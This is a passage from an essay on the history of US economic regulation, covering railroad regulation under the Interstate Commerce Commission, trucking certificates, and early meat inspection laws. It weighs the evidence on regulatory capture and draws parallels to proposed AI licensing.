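The railroads lost on pooling, which mattered greatly to them because their cartels kept collapsing, and they had to accept the short-haul clause. They won the commission, though it was weaker than the word "commission" now suggests. Olmstead and Rhode consider it much less powerful than the Bureau of Animal Industry, which Congress had created in 1884 to fight livestock disease.

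The railroads' request for legal pooling resembles the antitrust waiver that Sacks attacked more than it resembles AI licensing. However, pools were agreements about revenue, and their members gained directly from higher prices, whereas the AI companies say they want to agree on safety and the pace of development. An agreement to slow development could also reduce competition, but someone would have to show that it did.

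Scholars disagree about what produced the compromise. *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1989) argues that the two chambers represented different interests and could block each other, and that the *Wabash* decision helped end the deadlock. The timing fits this account, since negotiators reached a compromise within about six weeks of the decision. *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1993) replies that both chambers had already passed bills by the summer of 1886 and that the debates show some law was coming anyway. Kolko thought the same. If they are right, the decision affected the railroads' choices less than it seems, because the railroads already expected federal regulation and could only try to influence its form.

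### Kolko's railroads and his critics' shippers

Until the 1960s most historians believed that farmers and other shippers had won federal regulation over the railroads' bitter resistance. Gabriel Kolko's *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965) argued that the railroads had welcomed regulation. In his view they "were the most important single advocates of federal regulation" in those years, because they could not keep rates and profits stable by themselves. They also preferred dealing with the federal government to dealing with state legislatures, which they found more hostile and harder to influence.

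The best evidence for this is that railroad men publicly asked the government to make their cartel work. Albert Fink, who organized the southern pool and then ran the one between Chicago and the East, testified in favor of legal pooling enforced by a federal commission. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who shared Kolko's reading, described this testimony in *The Progressive Era*, published by the Mises Institute. He also quoted a document of the period which reported that railroad managers generally wanted a confederation "under governmental sanction and control."

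A private letter appears to go further. On 1 March 1884 Charles Francis Adams Jr., a director and soon the president of the Union Pacific railroad, wrote to a man named Long, probably the Massachusetts congressman John D. Long. He advised getting "an efficient Board of Commissioners" and argued that the wording of the bill hardly mattered, since "everything depends upon the men who, so to speak, are inside of it." The quotation is second-hand, from a passage that Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to technology regulation, reprinted without an archival reference in *big business vs regulation* (2008). It therefore deserves less weight than Fink's public testimony.

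Even if the wording is exact, the letter can be read innocently. Adams had spent ten years on the Massachusetts railroad commission and had believed in expert boards long before he joined the Union Pacific. He may have meant that good commissioners could make a bad law work. Carpenter and Moss's objection to the Olney letter of 1892 also applies here, since one man's hopes for a commission are not evidence of what its members did.

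Kolko conceded that the movement for federal regulation "was not, in any strict sense, deliberately initiated by the railroads," and that no law could have passed without support from shippers. But he argued that shippers were divided or unclear about what they wanted, and that the railroads could always find some group of shippers to back the version of the law they preferred. If he was right, the railroads could have steered the movement without having started it.

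The pooling ban is a problem for this account. Fink and the managers wanted a federal commission to enforce pools, but Congress made pooling a crime. If the railroads could always assemble enough shippers to get their way, they should have been able to do so on the issue they cared about most. Kolko's evidence shows convincingly that many managers wanted some kind of federal regulation, but it is much weaker on whether they wanted the Act that passed.

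The economist Robert Harbeson defended the older view in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1967), an article that borrowed the title of Kolko's book. He accepted that a few large companies can keep prices up more easily when nobody gives secret discounts. But he saw no proof that published rates had risen significantly or that railroads had earned unreasonable profits, even under the Elkins Act of 1903, a stronger law against rebates. The railroads did collect more per ton, because favored customers now paid the full rate. A farmer who had always paid the full rate lost nothing, and might do better against a large competitor who had been shipping at a discount. A ban on rebates could therefore benefit the public even though railroads supported it.

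Lee Benson's *Merchants, Farmers, and Railroads* (1955) gave the leading role in the push for regulation to New York City merchants. They were railroad customers who feared that the railroads' rates were sending trade to rival ports such as Philadelphia and Baltimore. Edward Purcell, writing in 1967, found no single business position. Merchants, manufacturers, oil producers and railroad managers each judged federal regulation by what it would do for them in a new national market.

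The House debates contain some support for Purcell. In December 1884 Abram Hewitt, a New York Democrat, complained that the House was forcing through measures that would "paralyze the business of the port". He claimed to speak for the city's businessmen, the same group that Benson credited with the movement. Both views may be right if New Yorkers objected mainly to Reagan's approach. In Poole and Rosenthal's figures, 18% of the voting members from the Middle Atlantic states preferred Reagan's bill to Cullom's in July 1886, but 75% voted for the compromise in January 1887.

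### The commission's first ten years

The commission began work in April 1887, and railroads immediately asked to be excused from the short-haul clause. The commissioners granted some temporary suspensions but did not extend them. In June, in a case involving the Louisville and Nashville, a southern railroad, they ruled that they would allow few exceptions. Harbeson cited a federal judge, Henry Friendly, who considered the opinion a model for other regulators. Ten years later the commission reported that it had eliminated the worst cases of discrimination against small towns everywhere except in parts of the Southeast.

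The courts then took away much of the act's force. In a case from the early 1890s, judges narrowed what counted as the "same line," which left more routes outside the long-and-short-haul clause. In *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway* (1897), the Supreme Court held that competition, in this case from boats, could make the circumstances of a long trip different enough to exempt a railroad from the clause. Railroads had charged less for long trips because they faced competition there, so the exception covered most of what Congress had tried to prohibit. In another decision that year, the Court confirmed that the commission could not set rates, so a railroad could replace an unlawful rate with one almost as high.

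The railroads fought the Act in court and were pleased to win, which needs explaining if the Act was a gift to them. Kolko did not claim that the early commission gave them what they wanted. He titled his chapter on 1891 to 1897 "Competition and crises: the failure of regulation," and thought this failure was why they went back to Congress for stronger laws.

### What investors expected

After 1887, short-haul rates fell, as the traditional account predicts, and long-haul rates rose moderately, as Kolko's followers would expect. But rising demand for freight could also have raised long-haul rates, and neither change shows whether the railroads' total profits rose.

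An *event study* tries to answer that question by inferring a law's expected effect on firms from unusual movements in their share prices. A share is a claim on future profits, so its price should change as soon as investors expect a law to alter those profits. If a railroad share pays $6 a year and investors want a 6% return, they will pay $100 for it. If a new law convinces them that the share will pay $6.60, its price should rise to $110, even before the law takes effect. The researcher estimates how the share price would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and attributes the difference to the law.

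Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that the Act raised railroad share prices significantly and that prices fell when the courts restricted the commission in the 1890s. She took this as support for Kolko's side, reasoning that the commission helped railroads enforce cartel-like agreements.

The fall in the 1890s is interesting because the railroads had brought about those rulings by resisting the commission's orders. One possible explanation is that each railroad gained by escaping a rule that it wanted its rivals to obey. An exception for one line let it cut its long-haul rate and keep charging more in towns that had no other railroad. If every line had the same freedom, the rate wars could return, and the industry as a whole could lose even though each railroad had good reason to fight its own case.

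Share prices can't show that the railroads sought the law, however, and they measure its effect only against what investors had expected. If shareholders had feared that Reagan's bill would pass, with its strict rules and no commission, they might have bid up railroad shares after the compromise even if it left the companies worse off than they would have been with no law.

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) offered a different explanation of how the railroads could have benefited. In their working paper, *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, the short-haul clause itself raises long-haul prices, even without a cartel.

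For example, suppose that each of several railroads is the only line serving one town and also competes for freight from Chicago. Every ton costs $2 to carry. Each railroad charges its town $5 a ton for 120 tons, a profit of $360, and charges $3 a ton from Chicago for 300 tons, a profit of $300. The clause then bars the railroads from charging their towns more than Chicago. If they all move to a single rate of $4, each might carry 160 tons for its town, a profit of $320, and 240 tons from Chicago, a profit of $480. Each railroad's total profit would rise from $660 to $800.

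The railroads can hold that price without an agreement because cutting it has become more expensive. A railroad that takes 50 cents off its Chicago rate must also take 50 cents off its town's rate, and so gives up $80 on the 160 tons it already carries from there. If competition still keeps the Chicago rate at $3, the town's rate falls to $3 as well. The town might then send 200 tons, and the railroad's total profit would drop to $500. The captive town gains in either case, while Chicago's shippers pay more only if the higher price holds. Whether the railroads gain depends on how hard they compete.

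To see which outcome investors expected, Gilligan and colleagues collected monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 for a group of coal mining companies and five groups of railroads. Coal companies stood in for short-haul shippers, since mines often depended on one line. For each group they estimated

return − interest rate = a + b₁(market) + b₂(bank activity) + b₃(iron output) + b₄(prices) + c₁(*Wabash*) + c₂(clause) + e

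The terms with a *b* account for ordinary movements in the economy, and *e* is random noise. The *Wabash* variable equals 1 in October and November 1886 and 0 otherwise, so c₁ captures anything unusual about those two months. The clause variable does the same for April and May 1887, when the commission started work. The estimates, in percent, were all positive.

| Group | Oct–Nov 1886 | Apr–May 1887 | Combined |
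|---|---|---|---|
| Coal companies | 9.1 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
| Chicago–East Coast lines | 3.3 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Southern railroads | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Western railroads | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Mainly short-haul railroads | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Iowa Pool railroads | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

(The paper's text gives 13.1% for the southern railroads, but its estimates add up to 10.1%.) Only the combined gains of the coal companies, the Chicago–East Coast lines and the southern railroads were statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence is therefore stronger for gains to some railroads than for gains to railroads in general. Still, the coal companies' gain is hard to reconcile with a law that served only the railroads, since at least one large group of customers seems to have expected to benefit. This matters under the definition of capture.

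The working paper also tested whether the law had rescued failing cartels. If it had, the railroads whose pools kept collapsing should have gained most. Their estimated gains were instead slightly smaller than other railroads', though the difference was too small to be reliable. Railroads gained more where revenue was high relative to the capital invested, which the paper interpreted as a sign of captive towns. They gained less where farmland was valuable and farmers presumably had more influence over state regulators.

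This test is fragile because it uses five parameters to explain ten estimates, one for each of the five railroad groups in each of two periods. Revenue relative to capital is also a crude sign of monopoly, since a busy competitive line could have high revenue for its capital too. The result is stronger evidence against Prager's explanation than for the alternative.

The published version, *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast 1990), differed significantly from the working paper. It still found that share prices responded to the approaching law as the theory predicted, but also that the commission's first interpretations of the short-haul clause reduced some of the railroads' gains. The three economists acknowledged that this was inconsistent with the clause being an important means of early regulation. The working paper's estimates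 for April and May 1887 had all been positive, but that period ended about two weeks before the Louisville and Nashville ruling, which may partly explain the difference.

Both versions conclude that several interests shared the benefits, but they disagree about whether the clause was responsible, so the railroads' gain has no settled explanation. If strict early rulings did cost the railroads money, investors had expected the commission to be more accommodating than it was, at least at first. Reagan had feared that it would be accommodating.

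### How the House voted

Votes in Congress are another way to look for the railroads' influence. On 30 July 1886 the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 to 104. Members from the former Confederacy voted 57 to 4 for Reagan's bill. Only 5% of members from New England, which had plenty of railroads and railroad investors, voted for it.

Gilligan and his co-authors had tried to predict this vote from each district's economic interests, using the amount of railroad capital, the return on it, the value of farmland, and whether the district was a rail center or lay beyond Chicago. Poole and Rosenthal compared that approach with a simple measure of ideology, which placed each member on a two-dimensional map based on the hundreds of votes he had cast on all subjects. One dimension ran from left to right, with the South at the end hostile to large corporations. The other mostly separated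 Northern farming areas from Northern cities.

Guessing that every member voted for Reagan's bill would have been right 56% of the time. Predictions based on the economic measures were right 81% of the time, those based on ideology 92%, and those based on both 96%. Adding the economic measures to ideology therefore improved the predictions slightly, but a member's general politics predicted his vote on railroads much better than the railroads in his state did.

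Northern investors had taken over many southern railroads after the Civil War, and the South had the most effective pool in the country. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that regulation appealed to southerners partly as a way to shift money from the North to the South. That interest is economic, but much broader than the price of a particular trip. The South's role fits neither Kolko's account nor a simple contest between Chicago and the small towns of Ohio.

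The coalition took years to form. Votes on railroad bills followed no clear ideological pattern before 1884, but they did by the end of that year. Other conflicts could still break the coalition. In December 1884, Republicans almost killed a House bill by proposing an amendment to ban racial discrimination on trains, which divided the bill's supporters over race.

The final House vote is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that the railroads got the law they wanted. If they had favored the compromise, members from states with the most railroad capital and the highest returns should have been more likely to vote for it. They were less likely to, even before controlling for ideology. This evidence is limited because the compromise passed by 230 to 48, by Poole and Rosenthal's count, and the economic measures predicted individual votes no better than assuming everyone voted yes.

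Ideology's success in predicting the votes does not rule out influence by the railroads. A member's general politics may already reflect the interests of the people who elected him, including railroad owners. He may also have traded his vote on freight for someone else's on silver coinage. The economic data described whole states, so they could easily fail to show a railroad's importance in one district. Poole and Rosenthal point out that the most important bargaining probably happened before anyone voted. If a railroad lawyer persuaded a few negotiators to keep the commission, the roll call would not reflect it.

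In the former Confederacy, support for regulation fell from 98% in the July vote to pass Reagan's bill to 91% in the January vote on the compromise. Poole and Rosenthal attribute the decline to disappointment with the compromise, which had replaced Reagan's courts with Cullom's commission.

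## The commission from 1903 to 1980: rate control and trucking permits

*Sunsetting the ICC* (Stone and Landry, 2004) describes the commission after the Supreme Court's rulings of the 1890s as little more than a collector of statistics. Over the next four decades Congress gave it new powers, some requested by the railroads and others by their customers, and its decisions favored each side in turn. It did not control who could enter the railroad business until 1920, or trucking until 1935.

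### A law for the railroads and a law for their customers

The railroads' clearest success was the Elkins Act of 1903. Rebates had been illegal since 1887, but large customers still demanded them, and because the network was overbuilt, they could threaten to take their freight to another line. By one estimate, rebates cost the railroads 10% of all their revenue. The act made it a crime for a railroad to depart from its published rate and for a customer to ask for or accept a rebate. Fines ran from $1,000 to $20,000. A railroad could now refuse a big customer's demand for a rebate, knowing that any rival that agreed to one would risk prosecution.

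There is good evidence that railroads sponsored the Elkins Act, but it is less certain that they wrote it. *Federal Regulation of Railroads During U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt's First Term* (dwkcommentaries, a history blog, 2014) states that the president of the Pennsylvania Railroad drafted the bill, but also that the Justice Department prepared a bill and sent it to Congress in early 1903. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Elkins Act* reports only that the Pennsylvania urged the measure on Senator Stephen Elkins of West Virginia, who introduced it in 1902, and that the larger railroads widely supported it.

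The Senate passed the Elkins Act of 1903 unanimously, and the House passed it by 250 to 6. The commission called the law "wise and salutary", though it complained that it still had no power to decide what rate was reasonable. By late 1904 critics were arguing that the Act had reduced rebates but had also helped railroads fix prices together.

Farmers and merchants, rather than the railroads, pushed for the Hepburn Act of 1906 because they wanted the commission to control rates. President Theodore Roosevelt made this his main request to Congress, and the House passed the bill with only seven votes against. In the Senate, conservatives acting for the railroads tried to give the courts broad power to overturn the commission's rates, according to a later dwkcommentaries post, *The Hepburn Act*. For five weeks Roosevelt secretly backed an amendment that would have limited judicial review. When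 it lacked the votes, he switched without warning to one that let the courts decide how far their review should go.

Even with that compromise, the Act let the commission replace an unreasonable rate with a maximum of its own, and the order was binding unless a court overturned it. Before 1906, the commission had to sue a railroad that ignored its orders, and the railroad lost nothing by waiting. Under the Act, a railroad that objected to an order had to sue to overturn it.

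Some railroad executives praised the resulting law. William C. Brown, a vice president of the New York Central, said in 1908 that its value to the railroads and most of the public could "hardly be overestimated". But he was referring to its tougher rules against rebates, and the railroads' allies had by then lost the fight over rate control. So his praise is weak evidence that railroads had wanted the whole law.

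### The refusals of 1911 to 1917

In 1910 the eastern railroads asked to raise all freight rates by 10%, and the western railroads also sought an increase, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads*. The commission turned down both groups in 1911 and set strict conditions for future requests. According to Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), in a series of cases up to 1917 the commission either refused the railroads or gave them a small part of what they sought. It hired its own lawyers to argue in some of these hearings, which it never did in general rate cases before or afterwards. Wholesale prices began to rise sharply in 1916, but the railroads got no substantial relief until March 1918.

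Shareholders can lose a great deal when the commission refuses even a modest rate increase. Suppose a railroad takes in $100 million, spends $70 million on wages, coal and other running costs, and pays $20 million in interest, which leaves $10 million in profit. If running costs rise by 10%, the profit falls to $3 million. A 5% increase in rates would restore $5 million of the loss if customers kept shipping as much.

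Mullin's *Railroad Revisionists Revisited* (2000) used an event study, the method Prager had applied to the 1887 Act, to measure how investors reacted to the commission's decisions. Several decisions caused railroad shares to fall by statistically significant and economically meaningful amounts. When the federal government took over the railroads in December 1917, during the First World War, their shares rose sharply.

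This is a difficulty for the revisionists, because Kolko's history of the railroads runs to 1916 and so covers most of the years in which investors were marking shares down because of the commission. Owners rarely welcome a government takeover, and their welcome here suggests they expected little from the regulator. The government had promised them payments based on recent earnings, so part of the gain in share prices may reflect generous terms. But such a promise raises a share price only if investors had been expecting lower earnings.

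Revisionists can argue that railroads wanted a friendly regulator and failed to keep one, but they then have to give up the claim that the railroads controlled the result. Mullin's finding is consistent with Prager's, because investors could reasonably have expected to gain from the weak commission of 1887 and later lost money under the strong one that Congress had created by 1910. Mullin concluded that scholars should study how regulation works and changes over time, as well as how it begins.

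### How the commission came to depend on the railroads

The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railroads to their owners on much better terms. It required the commission to set rates that would give the industry as a whole a fair return on its property. It also allowed pooling with the commission's approval, which was close to what Albert Fink had asked for in the 1880s. In exchange, the government could take part of the most successful lines' profits to help weaker ones.

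The Act also introduced the first federal control of entry, requiring railroads to get the commission's permission to build a new line or abandon an old one. Unlike a trucking permit, this resembles an AI licence in that newcomers to the industry have to spend heavily before they earn anything. But the permit probably made little difference because, as Stone and Landry point out, the cost of building and equipping a railroad was usually enough to keep new companies out.

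Huntington thought 1920 was the turning point in the commission's politics. He started from the idea that an agency needs supporters to protect its budget and powers. Until the war, farmers, merchants and several presidents had supported the commission against the railroads. This alliance weakened after it ended the worst discrimination, because shippers lost interest and the railroads decided they had better accept the commission. Farmers were losing influence as the country became more urban, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little enthusiasm for strict regulation. The commission therefore looked to the railroads for support.

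As evidence, Huntington compared freight rates with wholesale prices, setting both at 100 in 1913. From 1924 to 1929, rates stood at about 165 and prices at about 140. In the Depression, prices fell by more than 30%, but the commission granted emergency increases, and rates never dropped more than 11% below their 1929 level. In 1945, rates were still well above prices, at 173.8 compared with 151.6. He argued that the commission allowed this gap in return for the railroads' support.

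The figures fit his argument but don't prove it. Wholesale prices are only a rough guide to a railroad's costs, which include wages and interest on old debt. Congress had also ordered the commission to give the industry a fair return, so the commission was generous partly because the law required it.

The commission's conduct over antitrust law is harder to excuse. In 1932 the major western railroads made an agreement that set up an elaborate system for settling disputes over rates. Members of the commission knew about it for eleven years but never made the railroads file a copy. The Justice Department learned of the agreement in 1943 and asked to see it, and the railroads cancelled it nine days after handing it over. The commission then lobbied for a law to exempt such arrangements from antitrust prosecution. Congress passed one, the Reed-Bulwinkle Act, over President Truman's veto in 1948.

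In return, the railroads protected the commission politically. In 1950 the president proposed putting an appointed chairman in charge of administration at each of several regulatory agencies. Railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 to 13 but let almost identical plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission take effect.

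Huntington's title refers to a disease that gradually wastes the body. He believed the commission had tied itself to a declining industry and alienated everyone else. He wanted Congress to abolish it as an independent agency and give railroads, trucks and ships separate regulators inside the Commerce Department. In a later exchange, *The ICC Re-examined*, he noted that his critic, Williams, objected to putting the regulators in that department but did not defend the commission.

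This history is closer to the regulatory life cycle Bernstein described in 1955 than to Stigler's account of industries acquiring their regulators. If Huntington was right, the commission served its original supporters for about thirty years, then changed sides partly because those supporters had got much of what they wanted.

### Who wanted trucking permits

Trucks had begun to take the railroads' most profitable freight. In the mid-1920s the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate trucks crossing their borders, which left a regulatory gap like the one after *Wabash*. The railroads spent the next decade pressing Congress to fill it, and their representatives helped draft the legislation. State regulators and the commission joined the campaign. The commission admitted in 1932 that hardly anyone was asking it to protect customers from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation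 came "chiefly from the railroads", who wanted minimum rates to stop truckers from undercutting them.

Most truckers, farm organizations and industrial shippers at first opposed federal regulation of trucking, though some large long-distance trucking firms supported it from the start. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, later changed sides, and Huntington and Moore give compatible explanations. Huntington credited a promise that a separate bureau would handle trucking, away from the officials who dealt with railroads. Moore (1991), in *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation*, argued that federal regulation became more attractive to truckers after the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law that had let them write rules restricting competition among themselves.

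The campaign also appealed to public safety. An unemployed man with a truck could easily enter the business, and as rates fell, supporters of regulation warned that drivers were working longer hours and neglecting repairs. The alliance fits Yandle's account, although the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 regulated much more than brakes and working hours.

### What a newcomer had to prove

The Act required a trucking company that served the general public to hold a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" for its routes and the goods it carried. Under a "grandfather clause," companies already operating were entitled to a certificate without proving that the public needed their service, but the commission demanded detailed records of past operations. Truckers filed about 89,000 applications under the clause, and the commission granted fewer than a third, often with tight limits on territory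 or cargo. The process therefore hurt many small existing companies as well as newcomers.

A newcomer had to show that the public needed its service. Existing truckers could object, and if one of them was willing to provide the service, the commission turned the newcomer down. *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* (Kafoglis, 1977) explained that this test was hard to pass because the commission seldom approved an application that threatened the finances of existing firms. A better offer therefore weakened an application, since a company that charged less or delivered faster would take customers from those firms.

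The commission defended itself by pointing out that it approved over 80% of permit applications. Kafoglis answered that most of the successful ones were narrow, such as permission to serve one new factory, and that lawyers probably advised many would-be competitors not to apply, which kept them out of the approval rate.

The certificates also made trucking inefficient. A company with the right to haul freight from Cleveland to Buffalo might buy another firm's right to haul it from Buffalo to Pittsburgh. It then had to take freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road was much shorter. Other truckers could carry goods one way but weren't allowed to carry anything back.

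Truckers did not think the commission was on their side. Huntington found that in the late 1930s it let railroads set low rates to win traffic from trucks but usually rejected truckers' attempts to do the same. After the Second World War, truckers considered a campaign to escape its control. Around the time of Huntington's article, though, the commission rejected a cut in railroad rates for petroleum in California and Oregon, partly because it would hurt truckers, in a decision quoted by the free-market group FEE. By then truckers were getting some of the protection that the railroads had sought for themselves.

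### What deregulation revealed

Economists could estimate what this protection was worth because truckers bought and sold their certificates. In an example from Kafoglis, investors will put money into trucking for a return of 10%, but regulation allows 12%. A company with $80,000 in trucks and equipment then earns $9,600 a year, $1,600 more than investors need. If they expect the extra $1,600 to continue forever, the right to earn it is worth $16,000, because $16,000 invested elsewhere at 10% would earn the same amount.

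A trucker who buys the business in this example for $96,000 still earns $9,600, but that is now an ordinary 10% return. The extra profit from the restriction has gone to the first holder of the certificate. The buyer would still lose $16,000 if the government removed the restriction, so an industry can fight hard for a rule that no longer gives its members unusually high profits.

Associated Transport listed its operating rights at $976,000 in its accounts and sold them at auction in 1976 for $20.6 million. Kafoglis examined 43 rights sold between 1967 and 1971 without trucks or other property. Their owners had paid $776,800 in total and received $3,844,100, after holding them for about ten years on average. These prices are an imperfect measure of monopoly profit, because some of the value may have come from the commission's own rules. A trucker with an awkward route, for example, might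 pay a lot for a missing link. But a buyer would not have paid for the link if the commission had been willing to grant it for free.

The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 ended most of this regulation. Presidents Ford and Carter had appointed commissioners who favored competition, and Stone and Landry report that the commission was approving permit applications almost automatically before Congress acted. The truckers' association and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, strongly opposed the bill. Shippers, consumer advocates and Senator Edward Kennedy supported it.

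An applicant now had to show that it was fit, willing and able to provide a useful service. Objectors had to prove that the new service would be inconsistent with the public's needs, and could no longer block it by showing only that they would lose revenue to a competitor. The following figures come from Moore's 1991 article and his entry for Econlib, an online economics library.

| Measure | Before | After |
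|---|---|---|
| Price of a certificate | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | Close to zero |
| Licensed carriers | 17,000 in 1980 | Over 40,000 in 1990 |
| Rates for full truckloads, after inflation | 100 in 1977 | About 75 in 1982 |
| Union contract wages | 100 in the late 1970s | 88 in 1985 |
| Union members' share of trucking workers | About 60% in the late 1970s | 28% in 1985 |

Owners shared the gains with their drivers. Before the reform, regulated companies paid union members about 50% more than comparable workers earned in other industries. The drivers' union therefore had as much reason as the owners to defend the certificates.

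The recession of the early 1980s probably explains some of the fall in rates, since truckers were competing for less freight. An earlier episode is better evidence that regulation had kept rates high. Congress had exempted farm products from trucking rate regulation in 1935, and in the 1950s the Supreme Court ruled that fresh and frozen poultry counted as farm products. The Department of Agriculture found that trucking rates then fell by a third on average for fresh poultry and by 36% for frozen poultry.

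Only 14% of new applications in the first eleven months after the Act came from new carriers, according to *Status and Impact of the Motor Carrier Act of 1980* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Most of the early competition came from existing companies moving into one another's territory. The certificates had protected existing companies from each other as well as from new ones.

The truckers had warned that competition would make the roads more dangerous. Moore reported that fatal accidents per mile driven fell by 40% between 1978 and 1989. Better vehicles or other causes may explain this decline, but it is hard to reconcile with the truckers' warning. A California study found that safety depended on the number of inspections, not on economic regulation.

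### Which law resembles an AI licence

The trucking certificates introduced in 1935 kept newcomers out for decades, so they are a closer precedent for licensing than the 1887 Act, which required no permit. They are also the better example for critics who argue that a licence can entrench incumbents.

The damage in trucking came from requiring applicants to prove that their service was needed. Truckers still had to have certificates after 1980, but the number of carriers more than doubled and the certificates lost almost all their value. The effect of a licence depends largely on what applicants have to prove and whether their competitors can object. A safety licence for AI would normally require a developer to show that it can control its model's risks, which is closer to the 1980 test of fitness.

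Trucking also differs from AI in the cost of entry. A down payment on a truck was enough to start a company, so the certificate was the main obstacle. Training one of the most capable models already takes an enormous amount of money, so a licence would be a smaller additional obstacle. It would have an effect more like the trucking certificate's if it also covered smaller models that a startup could afford to train.

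The politics also differ, because the railroads asked Congress to restrict another industry, while the leading AI developers are asking for rules that would apply to themselves. Most truckers resisted regulation until late in the process, and in 1934 the industry still mostly opposed certificates. By the 1970s, however, it was spending millions of dollars on them and lobbying to keep them. An AI company's early support for rules may likewise be a poor guide to its later behavior.

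## Meat inspection, 1891 and 1906

Safety was the official purpose of the federal meat inspection laws of 1891 and 1906, while the trucking law mostly controlled prices and routes, even though its supporters talked about safety. The largest meatpackers supported both inspection laws by the time Congress passed them. Meatpacking is therefore a closer parallel to AI than the railroads are. The 1906 Act also came closer to licensing than the Interstate Commerce Act did, because a packing company could not ship meat across a state line until a federal inspector had approved it.

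### How Chicago came to dominate beef

In the 1860s most Americans who ate fresh beef bought it from a local butcher. Salted pork kept for months, but beef didn't preserve well, so railroads carried live cattle from Chicago to eastern cities for slaughter. The animals lost about a tenth of their weight on the way, and shippers paid freight on the hide, bone and waste that made up about 45% of each one.

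Shipping only the meat required cold rail cars. George Hammond, a packer with a plant near Chicago, sent beef to Boston in 1869. Ice discolored any meat it touched, so packers hung the carcasses from the roofs of the early cars. The carcasses swung on curves and rocked the cars, causing a number of wrecks. Gustavus Swift, a cattle buyer from Massachusetts, and the engineer Andrew Chase patented a much better car in 1879. Swift then opened "branch houses" in the East to store and sell his beef, and Hammond, Philip Armour and Nelson Morris did the same. Azzam and Anderson (1996) report in *Assessing Competition In Meatpacking*, a study for the Department of Agriculture, that by 1888 these four firms slaughtered about 89% of Chicago's cattle and produced two-thirds of the nation's dressed beef (beef shipped as carcasses).

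Large packers had other advantages besides refrigeration. *Playing the Defense* (Newman 2024) describes a line on which 157 men split the slaughter of a cow into 78 tasks and cut the time from nine hours to 35 minutes. (Patrick Newman is an economist at the University of Tampa and a fellow of the Mises Institute, a libertarian organization that published Rothbard's account of the railroads.) Large packers could also sell the fat and bones that a small butcher threw into the river. Because the packers owned their refrigerator cars, the railroads paid them for every mile the cars traveled, at first three-quarters of a cent going east from Chicago and one cent going west. At those rates, a car that went 1,000 miles each way earned its owner $17.50.

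Shoppers gained from this, as beef tenderloin fell from 27¾ cents a pound in 1883 to 16¾ cents in 1889. Local butchers could not match the new prices. Ranchers were unhappy because the price of cattle dropped from $25.56 a head in 1884 to $16.49 in 1891, and they blamed the packers. A Senate committee charged the four firms with fixing prices and dividing up territories. But there were 70% more cattle in 1890 than fifteen years earlier, which would have lowered prices even without a conspiracy.

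### The European bans and the 1891 Act

Between 1879 and 1883, Italy, France, Germany and other European countries banned American pork. They said they feared trichinosis, an illness caused by a parasitic worm in undercooked pork. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, and to $59 million by 1889.

German farmers wanted protection from cheap American meat, and a health ban was easier to defend than a tariff that openly raised food prices. Newman concedes that the Chicago firms did sell infected pork. But Americans usually cooked their pork, which kills the worm that causes trichinosis, and large parts of Germany without compulsory inspection had about as many deaths from the disease as the United States. The danger was real, but it doesn't fully explain the ban.

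At first, the packers did not ask for federal inspection because they worried that it would look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. When Congress considered creating the Bureau of Animal Industry in 1884 to fight livestock disease, the Chicago packers and stockyards led the opposition. They organized the Chicago Live Stock Exchange that February to "Kill the Bill" and called livestock contagion a myth, as Olmstead and Rhode recount. Congress created the bureau but cut its proposed budget from $250,000 to $150,000, limited it to about two dozen staff, and added an exemption for some diseased cattle on their way to slaughter. In the same year, a lobbyist for the packers proposed voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' own expense, though they later fought hard to avoid paying for inspection.

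The packers' rivals wanted inspection too. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap 1991) traces the 1891 law partly to local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to refrigerated beef, and to farmers who sold cattle to the packers and feared their power. The slaughterhouses claimed that Chicago beef came from diseased animals. Midwestern cattle raisers hoped that a federal stamp would reassure buyers and revive demand. Libecap connects the inspection law to the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which many of the same people supported for similar reasons.

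In 1889 butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require inspection of live animals before their meat could be sold. A steer killed in Chicago could not be inspected alive in Minnesota, so such a law would have shut out dressed beef. Armour & Co. challenged the requirement in court. The butchers' campaign may be the clearest attempt in this episode to use a safety rule against competitors, and the firms behind it were small ones trying to keep out large ones.

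Libecap found no evidence that American beef was a major health problem for American consumers. *If Only We Could Be Protected From the Disease of Rent-Seeking* (2016), a post on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek, quotes this finding and concludes that the butchers' warnings were illegitimate. That conclusion goes too far, because hardly anyone in the 1880s could have traced an illness to a particular piece of meat, and Olmstead and Rhode describe Chicago dairies in 1886 that butchered seriously ill cows and sold the meat. But the butchers who complained about Chicago's diseased cattle said little about disease in their own.

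Congress's first meat inspection law, passed in August 1890, covered only exports. An early version would have required inspection at the port and sixty days in salt for some pork, which would have forced the packers to change how they worked. Armour's lobbyist, former Illinois state senator William Campbell, got the inspections moved to Chicago and the pork rule limited to countries that insisted on it. The Bureau of Animal Industry (1908) later described the law as "a commercial rather than a sanitary measure." Germany was not satisfied, because the law did not cover the animals at slaughter.

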